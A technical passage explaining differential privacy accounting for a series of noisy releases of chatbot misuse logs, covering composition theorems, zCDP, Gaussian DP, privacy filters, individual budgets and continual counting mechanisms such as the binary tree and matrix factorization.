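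The 2010 formula never beats addition when epsilon is above about 0.69, and at ε = 0.1 it needs at least 35 releases to beat addition. Steinke's version does so from 31 releases at ε = 0.1 and from 111 releases at ε = 1. A monthly series at ε = 1 would take more than nine years to reach 111 releases, and its total epsilon would then be about 111, which gives effectively no protection. Advanced composition is much more useful for many small losses, such as the thousands of steps in training a generator, than for a dozen large ones.

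If the releases have different epsilons, the exact total is hard to compute. Murtagh and Vadhan proved in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) that the problem is #P-complete, a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-complete problems. They also gave an efficient method for approximating the total to any desired accuracy, so the difficulty is rarely an obstacle in practice. In their comparison, which used small epsilons, the advanced formula gave totals about 30–40% above the optimum.

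### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

All of these theorems use only the epsilon and delta of each release, so their bounds have to hold for the worst procedure with those values. A developer that adds Gaussian noise also knows which procedure it used. One release in the running example has an epsilon of about 1.07, close to the ε = 1 of the first series, but its privacy loss is usually within a few tenths of zero. The simple yes-or-no procedure has a loss of either 1 or −1 every time.

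Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a definition that keeps this information. A procedure satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) with parameter ρ if, for every pair of neighbours and every t ≥ 0,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

The left side is an average that gives more weight to large losses as t grows. If Z is Gaussian with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, the two sides are equal. The definition therefore requires large losses to be at least as rare as they would be with Gaussian noise. A count with sensitivity Δ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A procedure that satisfies pure ε-differential privacy has ρ of at most ε²/2. For ε = 1, that limit is 0.5, which is 25 times the ρ of one release in the example.

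Rho adds up over releases. For independent releases the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

E[e^(t(Z₁+Z₂))] = E[e^(tZ₁)] · E[e^(tZ₂)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)(ρ₁+ρ₂)).

Twelve releases at 0.02 have a rho of 0.24, and the releases don't need to use the same amount of noise. The developer may also design February's release after seeing January's, provided that February's procedure would satisfy its rho whatever January's output had been. (Overlapping time windows, and budgets that the developer changes along the way, need additional rules.)

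This total is low because each release uses fresh noise. If one draw of noise had to hide the same twelve contributions in a single count, rho would be 144 × 0.02 = 2.88.

To report an ordinary epsilon at the end, the developer needs a conversion, and its derivation is short. The probability that Z exceeds ε is at most the average of e^(t(Z−ε)), for any t above zero, since that quantity is at least 1 whenever Z exceeds ε. By the definition of zCDP, the average is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ − tε). The best choice, t = (ε − ρ)/(2ρ), gives a probability of at most e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to delta and solving for epsilon gives

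ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With delta = 10^-6 for the whole series, the running example has an epsilon of 1.07 after one release, 3.88 after 12, 7.03 after 36 and 13.9 after 120. Epsilon grows faster than the square root of the number of releases because the first term is proportional to that number. At this noise level, the first term would exceed the second only after about 2,760 monthly releases.

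The conversion to epsilon and delta should come last, after the monthly losses have been added up. Suppose the developer instead converts each month separately, with a twelfth of the delta for each. Every release then has an epsilon of 1.16, and these add up to almost 14. The stated guarantee for the year is far weaker than the earlier epsilon of 3.88, although the releases and the noise are the same. The advanced formula doesn't lower the total, since the monthly epsilons are above the range where it helps. A developer that records only pairs of epsilon and delta can't recover the lower figure later.

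### What a tester gains from a year of releases

With Gaussian noise, the guarantee at the end of the first year is much stronger than these figures suggest. The bound from an epsilon of 3.88 would allow a tester who accepts 1% false alarms to detect 48% of the people who are present, which would make the guarantee almost worthless. But researchers can calculate the best possible attack on Gaussian noise exactly, and it detects far fewer people at the same false alarm rate.

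Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define a guarantee directly in terms of the tester's task. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as the following problem. Someone draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and either mean 0 or mean μ, and the tester has to say which mean it was. The best strategy is to say "μ" whenever the number exceeds a threshold, which gives

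true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity Δ and noise σ satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = Δ/σ = √(2ρ), the smallest valid μ. The monthly count in the example has μ = 0.2. A 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for an absent user. If the user is present, the mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and the chance of passing the threshold increases from 1% to 1.7%. Over several releases, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. After twelve releases it is 0.69, and the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate is 5.1%.

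| Releases | Rho | μ | Epsilon at delta = 10^-6 | Detection rate of the best attack at 1% false alarms | Detection rate that this epsilon and delta allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 3.88 | 5.1% | 48% |
| 36 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 7.03 | 13% | 99.9% |
| 120 | 2.40 | 2.19 | 13.9 | 45% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the same 500 users are flagged all year, and someone who has all twelve noisy counts tries to pick them out of the 200,000. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this person would on average find at most about 26 of the 500 and wrongly accuse about 2,000 others. An epsilon of 3.88 would allow them to find around 240 at the same false-alarm rate.

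Dong and colleagues consider a μ of up to 0.5 reasonably private and 1 borderline. They call 3 basically non-private, and at that level a tester can keep both kinds of error to 7%. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. In the example, μ passes 0.5 with the seventh release, reaches 1 after 25 releases and would take almost 19 years to reach 3.

Gaussian DP is also useful for releases that don't use Gaussian noise. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem showing that when many releases each have a small privacy loss, the tester's task becomes increasingly like telling two bell curves apart. In their example, the combined curve for ten releases, each with a pure epsilon of 0.32, was within 0.013 of the Gaussian DP curve for μ = 1.

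### Why one epsilon can overstate the risk

An epsilon of 3.88 with a delta of 10^-6 guarantees only that large losses are rare. In the running example, the total loss after a year has a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.69, and it exceeds 3.88 less than once in ten million series, but epsilon and delta don't show this. A procedure whose loss is often close to 3.88 could satisfy the same pair, and the 48% is the limit for that procedure. A more precise conversion removes only part of the gap. For Gaussian noise, the smallest correct epsilon after twelve releases is 3.23, and a reader who knew only this figure would still have to allow for a detection rate of 25%.

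The 2020 US census shows how much this can matter. The Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 for its redistricting data, at a delta of 10^-10, a number so large that critics doubted the data were protected at all. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) starts from the underlying zCDP guarantee and calculates the pure epsilon that would limit a tester equally strictly at a given false-positive rate. That epsilon is about 4.25 at 1% false positives and 2.94 at 5%. The guarantee is therefore stronger than 19.61 suggests, but still weak, because a pure epsilon of 4.25 permits a detection rate of about 70% at 1% false positives.

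Terada and colleagues raise two further objections to reporting a single pair. First, the choice of delta is partly arbitrary, so a developer can make its guarantee look better without changing the releases. The same twelve releases in the running example have an epsilon of 3.56 at a delta of 10^-5 and 4.94 at 10^-10. Second, a nonzero delta permits catastrophic failures, such as the publication of someone's entire log. zCDP and Gaussian DP rule these out at any finite parameter, but converting to a single pair loses that assurance.

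*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez et al., 2025) proposes that developers report μ instead. It found that in many practical cases μ carried nearly the same information as the complete list of valid pairs. For readers used to epsilon, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) suggests treating μ as roughly a fifth of a pure epsilon, or a third where very unlikely events can be ignored. A year of releases in the example then corresponds to a pure epsilon of about 3.5 by the cautious rule, or 2.1 if very unlikely events are ignored.

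The cautious figure is close to 3.88 because an attack's advantage depends on its false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, twelve releases make a positive result about five times as likely when the person is in the data as when they are not. At one false alarm in a million, the factor is about 24. An attack this strict detects only about one person in 40,000, but a positive result is strong evidence. If even one confident identification would be a disaster, for instance because the person would be arrested, the larger epsilon is the better guide. For an ordinary user who wants to know how likely exposure is, μ is more useful.

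These attack figures also depend on the noise being Gaussian. If the developer knows only that its procedure satisfies zCDP with a rho of 0.24, the formula that Terada and colleagues use gives a limit of about 6.4% at 1% false alarms, instead of 5.1%. That difference is small, but the error can be larger if the developer looks up the μ that matches a published epsilon and delta, because a procedure can satisfy that pair without satisfying that μ. The developer has to derive μ from how the procedure works.

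### Rényi and numerical accounting

Two other methods appear often in privacy software, and each removes a particular error. Rényi accounting is named after the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It uses the same average E[e^(tZ)] as zCDP, but keeps a separate limit for each t instead of fitting them all under one formula with a single rho. The developer adds up the limits for each t over all releases, then picks the t that gives the smallest epsilon. For Gaussian noise alone, this doesn't change the result, because one rho already describes the loss exactly. Separate limits help when the procedure uses a random sample of the data at each step, as private training of a generator does. Sampling makes most losses much smaller, but Dong and colleagues point out that zCDP does not reflect this reduction. Rényi accounting can, because its limits don't have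 to fit a single formula.

Rényi accounting and zCDP are both still inexact because they use averages to calculate the probability of a large loss. For twelve releases in the running example, the exact value is 3.23. The simple formula gives 3.88, and the tighter conversion that Terada and colleagues recommend gives 3.46.

Numerical accounting removes the rest of this error by working with the distribution of Z directly. The software rounds the possible losses of each release to a fine grid, then combines the releases with a fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that quickly computes the distribution of a sum. According to Steinke, the result can come as close to the optimum as the user wants. The only remaining error comes from rounding. A finer grid reduces it but takes more computing time, and if the software always rounds losses up, the error can only overstate the privacy loss.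 A developer whose releases use only Gaussian noise doesn't need numerical accounting, because the exact formula is short enough for a spreadsheet.

Better accounting lets a developer publish more under the same stated limit. With a budget of 3.88 at delta = 10^-6, the simple formula allows twelve monthly releases and the exact calculation allows sixteen. The four extra releases are valuable to researchers but reduce users' privacy, raising the best attack's detection rate from 5.1% to 6.3% at a 1% false alarm rate.

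## Keeping one account over overlapping logs and changing plans

So far, each of the twelve releases has used a new month of data and the same amount of noise. A real series would probably be less regular. The developer may want to reuse older months, use more of the privacy budget when a new scam appears, or supply several research groups at once. It then has to track which releases used a given person's data and how much each revealed.

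### Separate months, rolling windows and a growing archive

If each release uses only its own month's conversations, a January conversation affects only the January release, so its cumulative rho after a year is 0.02 instead of 0.24. This follows from parallel composition. When releases use separate parts of the data and no privacy unit appears in two parts, the cumulative loss is the largest single loss, not the sum.

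In *Differentially-private Continual Releases against Dynamic Databases*, Pan (2023) proves a more general version that also covers overlapping data. For each privacy unit, the developer adds up the losses of only the releases that used it. The guarantee for the whole series is the largest total that any unit could reach. This holds because basic composition multiplies one probability ratio per release, and that ratio is 1 for any release that did not use the unit.

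The table compares three schedules at the end of the first year. With rolling windows, each release uses the latest three months of conversations, while with a growing archive it uses all conversations since January.

| Schedule | Releases that use a January conversation | Rho for that conversation | Epsilon at delta = 10^-6 | Rho for a user active all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate months | 1 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.24 |
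| Rolling three-month windows | 3 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Growing archive | 12 | 0.24 | 3.88 | 0.24 |

Someone who uses the chatbot all year has data in all twelve releases under either schedule, so parallel composition doesn't apply and their losses add up to a rho of 0.24. The schedule matters for occasional users. Someone active only in January has the same rho as the January conversation. Someone active in January and March has a rho of 0.04 with separate months but 0.10 with rolling windows, because five windows include at least one of those months.

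The last column assumes that the noise in each release hides everything an account contributes to that release. This is harder with longer windows. If the developer sets the noise to hide one month of a user's conversations, a user who contributes equally in all three months can shift a count three times as far. Rho grows with the square of the shift, so this user's loss is 0.18 per release.

Overlapping windows do not improve simple counts. At conversation level, a three-month count with a rho of 0.02 has an error of 5. The developer could instead publish separate monthly counts at a rho of 0.06, with the same total privacy loss for each conversation. The sum of three monthly counts also has an error of 5, and each monthly count is more accurate. Overlapping windows can still help when training a generator, because three models trained on one month each cannot be added together to get one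 trained on a quarter.

### Block accounting and the retirement of data

Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, tested how much combining data helps. They trained a neural network to predict the length of New York taxi rides. When they split the data into blocks of fewer than a million rides and added noise to each block separately, training failed. With blocks of five million rides, the result was still 8% worse than with combined data.

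Their system, Sage, allows such combinations and keeps a separate account for each block of data, such as one day's records. A model may use any set of blocks, and Sage adds the model's privacy loss only to those blocks. Once a block's total loss reaches a preset limit, no later model may use it. New blocks start with a loss of zero, so the company can keep training models as long as new data arrive quickly enough. The privacy guarantee holds even if earlier models influence later data, as when a recommendation system changes what people click on.

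With a limit of 0.24 per month of data, the growing archive would become a rolling window. January's conversations would reach the limit with the December release, and each later release would drop the oldest month. In experiments with a total epsilon of 1, Sage could handle more than fifteen new models a day and release each within a day on average. With older accounting methods, the average wait exceeded three days once more than twelve models arrived per day.

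Sage also counts failed attempts against the privacy budget. It first trains a model with a small budget, tests it with differential privacy, and doubles either the budget or the amount of data if the quality is too low. Because of the doubling, the failed attempts together use no more of the budget than the successful one. If a developer generates several versions of a synthetic dataset and uses the real logs to choose the best one to publish, it would have to count the unpublished versions too.

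Sage's main guarantee covers single records, so it protects repeated facts as poorly as conversation-level privacy does. Lécuyer and colleagues call this a key limitation. The same theory works with one block per user, but then a new block appears only when someone new signs up. In the running example, a user active every month would reach 0.24 after twelve releases. To keep 200,000 usable accounts, the developer would need about 16,700 new users a month to replace those it retires. Lécuyer and colleagues think mature companies are unlikely to grow fast enough.

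Retiring a month's data, or even deleting the logs, limits only further loss, because the earlier releases remain public.

### Endless series

A guarantee called w-event privacy lies between protecting a user-month and protecting everything a user ever writes. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed it in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* for data that never stop arriving. Two streams are neighbours if they differ in one user's data and all the differences fall within w consecutive time steps. The developer has a fixed privacy budget for any w consecutive steps, and the budget used in one step becomes available again once the window has moved past it.

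With w = 12 months, the running example could continue forever at a rho of 0.24. This protects any episode of up to twelve months as a whole, such as a pregnancy or a lawsuit, no matter when it starts. A chronic illness that a user mentions for three years has weaker protection, with a rho of 0.72.

Longer windows require more noise. In an example from *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 divided evenly over the window gives an error variance of 32 for four time steps and 128 for eight. With Gaussian noise and a fixed rho, doubling the window only doubles the variance. Du and colleagues also let users choose different windows, so a few people who want eight steps of protection don't force the extra noise on everyone else.

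The developer can also divide the budget unevenly over time. *LDP-IDS* (2022) describes two standard methods, budget distribution and budget absorption. Both begin with a private test of how much the data have changed since the last publication. If the change is smaller than the error a new publication would have, the developer repeats the old one and saves the rest of that step's budget. Budget distribution gives each new publication an exponentially shrinking share of what is left in the window. Budget absorption starts with equal shares and lets a publication use the shares that earlier steps saved. Researchers would get better data in months when misuse changes a lot. But the test would probably not detect a new misuse with eight users, so the developer might republish old data even though a rare and important misuse had started.

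If the releases continue indefinitely, the developer has to make them noisier over time to keep a regular user's total privacy loss finite. If each monthly release has 11/12 of the previous one's rho, starting from 0.02, the total never exceeds 0.24, but the noise grows by 4.4% a month. The standard deviation of the noise in the count of flagged users rises from 5 in the first release to 8 in the twelfth, 65 in the sixtieth and 886 in the 120th, by which time it is larger than the 500 users the developer is counting.

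Under a slower schedule, with rho inversely proportional to the square of the release number and the total again 0.24, the noise starts at 1.9 and reaches 222 at the 120th release. But any steadily shrinking schedule with a finite total eventually makes the noise grow faster than the square root of the number of releases. Pan describes earlier work that used exponentially shrinking budgets and notes that this approach needs an exponentially growing database. In the 11/12 example, the number of flagged users would have to rise by about 69% a year to keep the relative error constant.

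### When findings change the plan

Misuse researchers would often want to change the plan. If April's release suggests a new kind of scam, they may ask for a more accurate release in May. The developer could already use earlier releases to design later ones, provided it had fixed each rho in advance. Granting this request would make May's rho depend on what April's release showed.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) explains why accounting for changing plans requires new theorems. If a developer keeps publishing noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold, it can't know in advance how many it will publish, so it can't state a fixed guarantee. The paper defines two tools for such cases. A privacy filter is a stopping rule that blocks any release that would take the total privacy loss over a preset budget. A privacy odometer gives a running upper limit on the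 loss so far, without a preset budget.

The obvious way to build a filter is to put the parameters used so far into a composition theorem and stop when the result reaches the budget. Rogers and colleagues proved that this works for basic composition but not for the advanced theorem. For zCDP, simple addition works. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, proved this for the closely related Rényi guarantees, and the result carries over directly. In the notation used for zCDP above, with Z for the loss of each release and any t above zero, the proof follows the quantity

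M_k = e^(t(Z₁+…+Z_k) − t(t+1)(ρ₁+…+ρ_k)).

M starts at 1. The earlier results determine ρ_k before the developer draws the new noise, so by the definition of zCDP the next release cannot raise M on average. The average of M is therefore at most 1 when the series stops. If the ρ values never total more than 0.24, the average of e^(t(Z₁+…+Z_k)) is at most e^(t(t+1)·0.24), which is the zCDP condition for ρ = 0.24.

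A developer with a yearly rho budget of 0.24 has used 0.08 by the end of April. It could triple May's rho to 0.06, which reduces the noise in the count of flagged users from 5 to 2.9. That leaves 0.10 for the other seven months, or about 0.014 each, which raises the noise in those months to 5.9.

The decision must depend on earlier releases or outside information, not on the raw logs. Suppose an employee reads one user's alarming conversations in April and raises the May budget because of them. The lower noise in May would reveal something about that user, and the proof would not cover that leak.

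For guarantees stated as epsilon and delta, *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gave a filter that matches the advanced composition theorem, including its constants. However, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a filter based on exact numerical accounting can exceed its stated budget, even if every release satisfies a pure guarantee. Epsilon and delta grow by at most a factor that depends on powers of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

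A developer that adds only Gaussian noise can avoid this problem by using μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. A filter that adds up the squares of μ is exact for this noise, so the developer in the running example could change its plans and still make the sixteen releases that exact accounting allows. The Rényi filter is a better choice for generators trained on random samples of the logs because, as Regehr and colleagues note, μ doesn't capture the protection that sampling gives.

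Odometers are useful when the developer doesn't know how long the series will run, but they give looser bounds on privacy loss. Rogers and colleagues proved that in some cases no odometer can match the best filters. Feldman and Zrnic build a simple substitute from a chain of small filters. Suppose each filter has a rho budget of 0.05 and each release uses 0.02. A third release would not fit in the first filter, so the developer starts a second. After twelve releases, the developer has used six filters and reports a rho of 0.30, although the releases total 0.24. The extra 0.06 is the unused budget in the six filters, which a better-chosen filter size would avoid.

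### Separate budgets for individual users

All these rules assume that every user loses as much privacy as anyone could have lost in the same release, but most people affect most results very little. A user without a flagged conversation adds zero to the count of flagged users, so removing that user wouldn't change the count. Feldman and Zrnic's individual accounting uses this by calculating each person's loss from that person's own data. If 500 of 200,000 users were flagged in a month, the other 199,500 would have zero privacy loss from that month's count.

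They combine this with a filter for each person. Before each release, the developer leaves out anyone whose total privacy loss would exceed the limit. This gives an ordinary zCDP guarantee with rho equal to that limit. It works because whether a user stays in depends only on that user's own data and the published results, so removing one person never changes who else takes part.

For synthetic text, the savings would probably be smaller, since every conversation used in training affects the generator. Private training algorithms limit how far one person's data can move the model at each step, but many people's data move it less than that. Feldman and Zrnic count only the actual movement against each person's privacy budget and use the remainder for additional training steps.

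The drawback is that dropping users who have used up their privacy budgets biases the results. Suppose 500 users are flagged each month, of whom 50 are the same people every time and 450 are new. In the thirteenth month, the 50 persistent users have used up their budgets and the developer drops them. The published count falls from about 500 to about 450, so misuse appears to have fallen by 10% when it hasn't, and the data omit the most persistent offenders. Feldman and Zrnic state explicitly that the answers are accurate only for the users who remain.

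The developer can't simply publish a list of the dropped users or their exact number, because each person's total depends on private data. It may tell users their own totals. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem in a system that measures whether online ads lead to purchases. Each device keeps its own budget. If the noise is large enough to hide a $100 purchase, a $70 purchase can use up only 70% of the nominal epsilon. A device that has used up its budget still sends reports, but empty ones, so that nobody can tell it has dropped out.

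Those empty reports distort the results without any visible sign. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore add a second, noisy count of the reports that a spent budget may have affected, so the advertiser can estimate the largest possible error. A chatbot developer could similarly publish a noisy count of the flagged users it had dropped. That count would also reveal a little about those users each month, so the developer would have to reserve part of their budgets for it from the start.

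### Several series at once

The developer might run a public monthly series, answer follow-up questions from a university group, and publish usage statistics, all from the same logs. The cumulative privacy loss has to include all three. A researcher could also use an answer from one system to choose a question for another, then return to the first.

Such back-and-forth can break a system that looks private. For example, a system could publish a random number between one and a million with its first answer, then hand over the entire log to anyone who submits that number as the next query. If people had to choose their queries in advance, the system would release the log only once in a million times and could satisfy the definition with a delta of 10^-6, but anyone who reads the first answer before choosing the next query can get the log every time.

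Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (*Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, 2026) study systems that keep publishing as new data and queries come in. They prove that the usual composition rules still hold when several such systems run at once, even if an attacker switches between them and influences the new data. Privacy filters also remain valid in this setting. Each system must be private against this kind of attacker on its own, which rules out the system with the random number.

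The important exception is parallel composition, which can fail for systems with a nonzero delta that accept new data after they have started. Suppose each system has a small chance of outputting a message that it will publish everything it receives. An attacker who can start any number of systems can wait for this message and then direct the victim's data to the system that produced it. The attack succeeds almost every time, even though the victim's data enter only one system. Henzinger and colleagues show that pure guarantees, where delta is zero, don't have this problem. For nonzero delta, they give an exact rule that limits the chance that any system fails.

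The exception matters for misuse logs because people can read a release and change their behaviour in response. A developer can avoid this problem by closing each month's log before generating that month's release, so that no new data enter partway through.

### Recipients who pool their copies

The developer could give each research group its own budget. Lécuyer and colleagues mention this option for a company's own developers, but only if the company will assume they won't collude. Suppose three groups each receive an independently generated release every month at a rho of 0.02. If they pool their copies, the total is 0.06 a month and 0.72 a year. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best attack on Gaussian noise then detects 13% of the people who are present, instead of 5.1% with one group's releases for the year. A data breach at two of the groups would have the same effect, even if no group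 had bad intentions.

If all the groups may see the same level of detail, the developer can give them identical copies. Pooling identical copies reveals nothing new.

A harder case arises when a developer wants to give a vetted institute more accurate data than it gives the public. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this without extra privacy loss when the groups pool their copies. Suppose the institute's count of flagged users has a rho of 0.08, so its noise has a variance of 6.25. The developer takes this noisy count, adds more noise with a variance of 18.75 and publishes the result. The public count's noise then has a variance of 25, as if the developer had generated the count separately at a rho of 0.02. Someone with both versions learns nothing beyond what the institute's version shows, so the combined rho is 0.08, rather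 than the 0.10 it would be if the two counts had independent noise.

The method also works in the other order. If the developer released the public count first and later decides to trust the institute, it takes a second noisy count at a rho of 0.06. Averaging the two, with a weight of one quarter on the public count and three quarters on the new one, gives a variance of 6.25, as before. The losses from different months still add up, so after twelve months at 0.08 each, the total rho is 0.96 for anyone with the institute's copies.

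The proof covers only procedures that calculate some numbers and add independent noise to each. The developer must also be able to increase the noise by adding more, as with Gaussian and Laplace noise. The proof doesn't cover synthetic conversations from a privately trained language model. Training adds noise at thousands of steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous ones, so the developer can't turn an accurate model into a less accurate one by adding noise at the end. If the generator instead writes conversations from a fixed set of noisy statistics, the developer can apply the method to the statistics and generate a separate dataset from each version.

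For other generators, Andersson and colleagues describe a fallback that works with any private procedure. The developer makes independent releases at doubling values of rho, such as 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and gives each group the most accurate release it is allowed to have. If someone obtains all three, the total rho is 0.14, which is less than twice the highest value. But a group that the developer would trust with a rho of 0.07 gets only the 0.04 release.

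## Treating a whole series of releases as one mechanism

Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from releases that were designed separately, each with its own noise. A developer can instead set one privacy guarantee for the whole series and design all the releases jointly to meet it with as little noise as possible. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) introduced this approach, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) developed it independently. Its motivating example was a website where people check whether they might have swine flu, while health officials follow the outbreak from constantly updated figures.

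Under continual observation, data arrive in steps and the mechanism publishes an updated answer after each step. The definition of differential privacy stays the same, but it now applies to the whole sequence of answers y₁, …, y_T. The answers no longer need independent noise, so the developer can use one noisy number in several of them. This reuse is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

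The standard test case is a running count, here the number of conversations showing a given kind of misuse since the series began. The comparisons below start with the case where each person has at most one such conversation in the whole series.

### A running count over eight months

The binary tree mechanism, which both groups proposed in 2010, stores noisy sums over periods of different lengths. For eight months, it stores 15 sums: eight for single months, four for pairs of months, two for blocks of four, and one for all eight. The developer calculates each sum when its last month ends and adds noise to it once. To publish a running total, the developer adds up the fewest stored sums that cover the months so far.

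| After month | Stored sums that make up the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

The sums needed for each total follow the binary form of the month number. Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, so the total after month 7 needs three sums, and no other total needs more.

Each conversation counts toward exactly four of the 15 stored sums. A conversation from month 6, for example, counts toward the sums for month 6, months 5–6, months 5–8 and months 1–8. If the developer adds Laplace noise to each sum with an epsilon of ε/4, basic composition guarantees ε for all 15 sums together, and therefore for every total built from them. Laplace noise for a count with epsilon ε has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so the noise in each stored sum has a standard deviation of 4√2/ε, or about 5.7/ε. The total after month 7 combines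 three stored sums (months 1–4, months 5–6 and month 7) with independent noise, so its noise has a standard deviation of √3 × 5.7/ε, or about 9.8/ε.

Over T periods, a conversation appears in at most 1 + ⌊log₂ T⌋ stored sums, and a total never needs more sums than that. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) derives the noise for any T from these two facts. Increasing the number of periods from eight to 365 raises the maximum number of sums per conversation only from four to nine.

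### When the tree beats simpler designs

The most obvious alternative is to recalculate the total every month and add fresh noise. A conversation from the first month then affects all T totals, so each total can have a budget of only ε/T, and its noise has a standard deviation of √2·T/ε.

The developer could instead add noise to each month's count and publish the sum of the noisy counts so far. Each conversation then affects only one count, so every count can use the whole of ε. The noise in the total grows, but only to √(2T)/ε after T months.

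Chan and colleagues also described a two-level counter, which stores noisy counts for single periods and for blocks of about √T periods, so each conversation appears in two stored sums. Kumar, Strohmer and Vershynin (2024) report in *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* that the error after t steps grows with √t for simple addition, with the fourth root of t for two levels, and with (ln t)^1.5 for the tree.

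The table gives the noise in the least accurate total, because growth rates don't determine which design is best for a short series. The Laplace columns show the standard deviation multiplied by ε. The Gaussian columns show the standard deviation as a multiple of the noise a single count would need at the same rho.

| Design | Laplace, 12 releases | Laplace, 365 releases | Gaussian, 12 releases | Gaussian, 365 releases |
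|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 17 | 516 | 3.5 | 19 |
| Adding separately noised periods | 4.9 | 27 | 3.5 | 19 |
| Two levels | 6.3 | 17 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Binary tree | 9.8 | 36 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

With Laplace noise, the tree is twice as noisy as simple addition after a year of monthly releases and a third noisier after a year of daily ones. It first becomes less noisy than simple addition at 901 releases, which would take a monthly series 75 years, and it is always less noisy from 1,211 releases onward. The two-level counter is less noisy than the tree until roughly a million releases.

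Gaussian noise suits the tree better. It only has to grow with the square root of the number of sums a conversation appears in, so a conversation in four sums needs twice the noise instead of four times. The tree then ties with simple addition at 12 releases and is consistently better from 21. In the running example, with rho = 0.02, the noisiest total after two years of monthly releases would have noise of about 22 with the tree and 24 with simple addition. After ten years, the figures would be 32 and 55.

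These gains apply only to running totals. A researcher who wants to know whether misuse rose in May needs the count for May, and the basic tree makes that count less accurate. In a twelve-month tree with Gaussian noise, each single-month count has noise of 10, compared with 5 if the developer publishes the months separately.

### Choosing the noise with matrices

All these designs are special cases of a more general method, matrix factorization. Write the true monthly counts as a list x. The running totals are then Ax, where A is a square table of numbers with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The developer splits A into two matrices with A = BC and publishes

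B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz,

where z is a list of independent noise values. C determines which combinations of months receive noise, and B assembles the totals from them. If C leaves the counts as they are and B = A, the result is simple addition. If C = A and B does nothing, every total gets fresh noise. For the tree, C lists the stored sums.

With Gaussian noise, the lengths of C's columns and B's rows determine the error, where length means the square root of the sum of squared entries. One conversation shifts Cx by at most the length of C's longest column, so the noise in z must be proportional to that length. Multiplying by B then scales the noise in each total by the length of the corresponding row of B. The developer looks for a factorization that keeps the product of the two lengths small.

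A good choice is to make B and C equal, so that each is a square root of A. The entries from the diagonal downward are then 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, with the k-th entry after the first equal to (2k choose k)/4^k. The noise in the least accurate of T totals, as a multiple of the noise for a single count, is the sum of the squares of the first T entries. This multiple is 1.85 for 12 releases and 2.94 for 365, compared with 3.5 and 8.5 for the tree.

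In the running example, this reduces the noise in the total after twelve months from 17.3 to 9.3. The noise in the monthly counts rises from 5 to as much as 7.7, which is a smaller increase than under the tree. Researchers who care about both the year's total and the monthly changes might accept that tradeoff. The developer must choose the length of the series before the first release, because the noise in that release depends on it.

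The square-root factorization improves on the tree by a constant factor. Both multiples grow with the logarithm of T, but each doubling of the series eventually adds about 1 to the tree's multiple and about 0.22 to the square-root factorization's. Harrison and Leeman note that later factorizations have improved on such bounds only by additive constants.

Comparisons between Laplace and Gaussian noise depend on how the developer states its guarantee. If the developer needs to meet only epsilon = 1.07, which corresponds to rho = 0.02, it could use Laplace noise of 1.3 per month instead of Gaussian noise of 5. The twelve-month total would then have noise of 4.6, half that of the matrix square root. Over 365 releases, the matrix square root has less noise, at 15 compared with 25 for simple addition with Laplace noise. The Laplace design has less noise over twelve months partly because it protects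 people less. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best attack on it detects 2.9% of the people who are present, compared with 1.7% for the Gaussian design.

### Limits on any private counter

No design can make the error independent of the length of the series. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2010 that the error of a counter with a pure guarantee must grow at least logarithmically with T.

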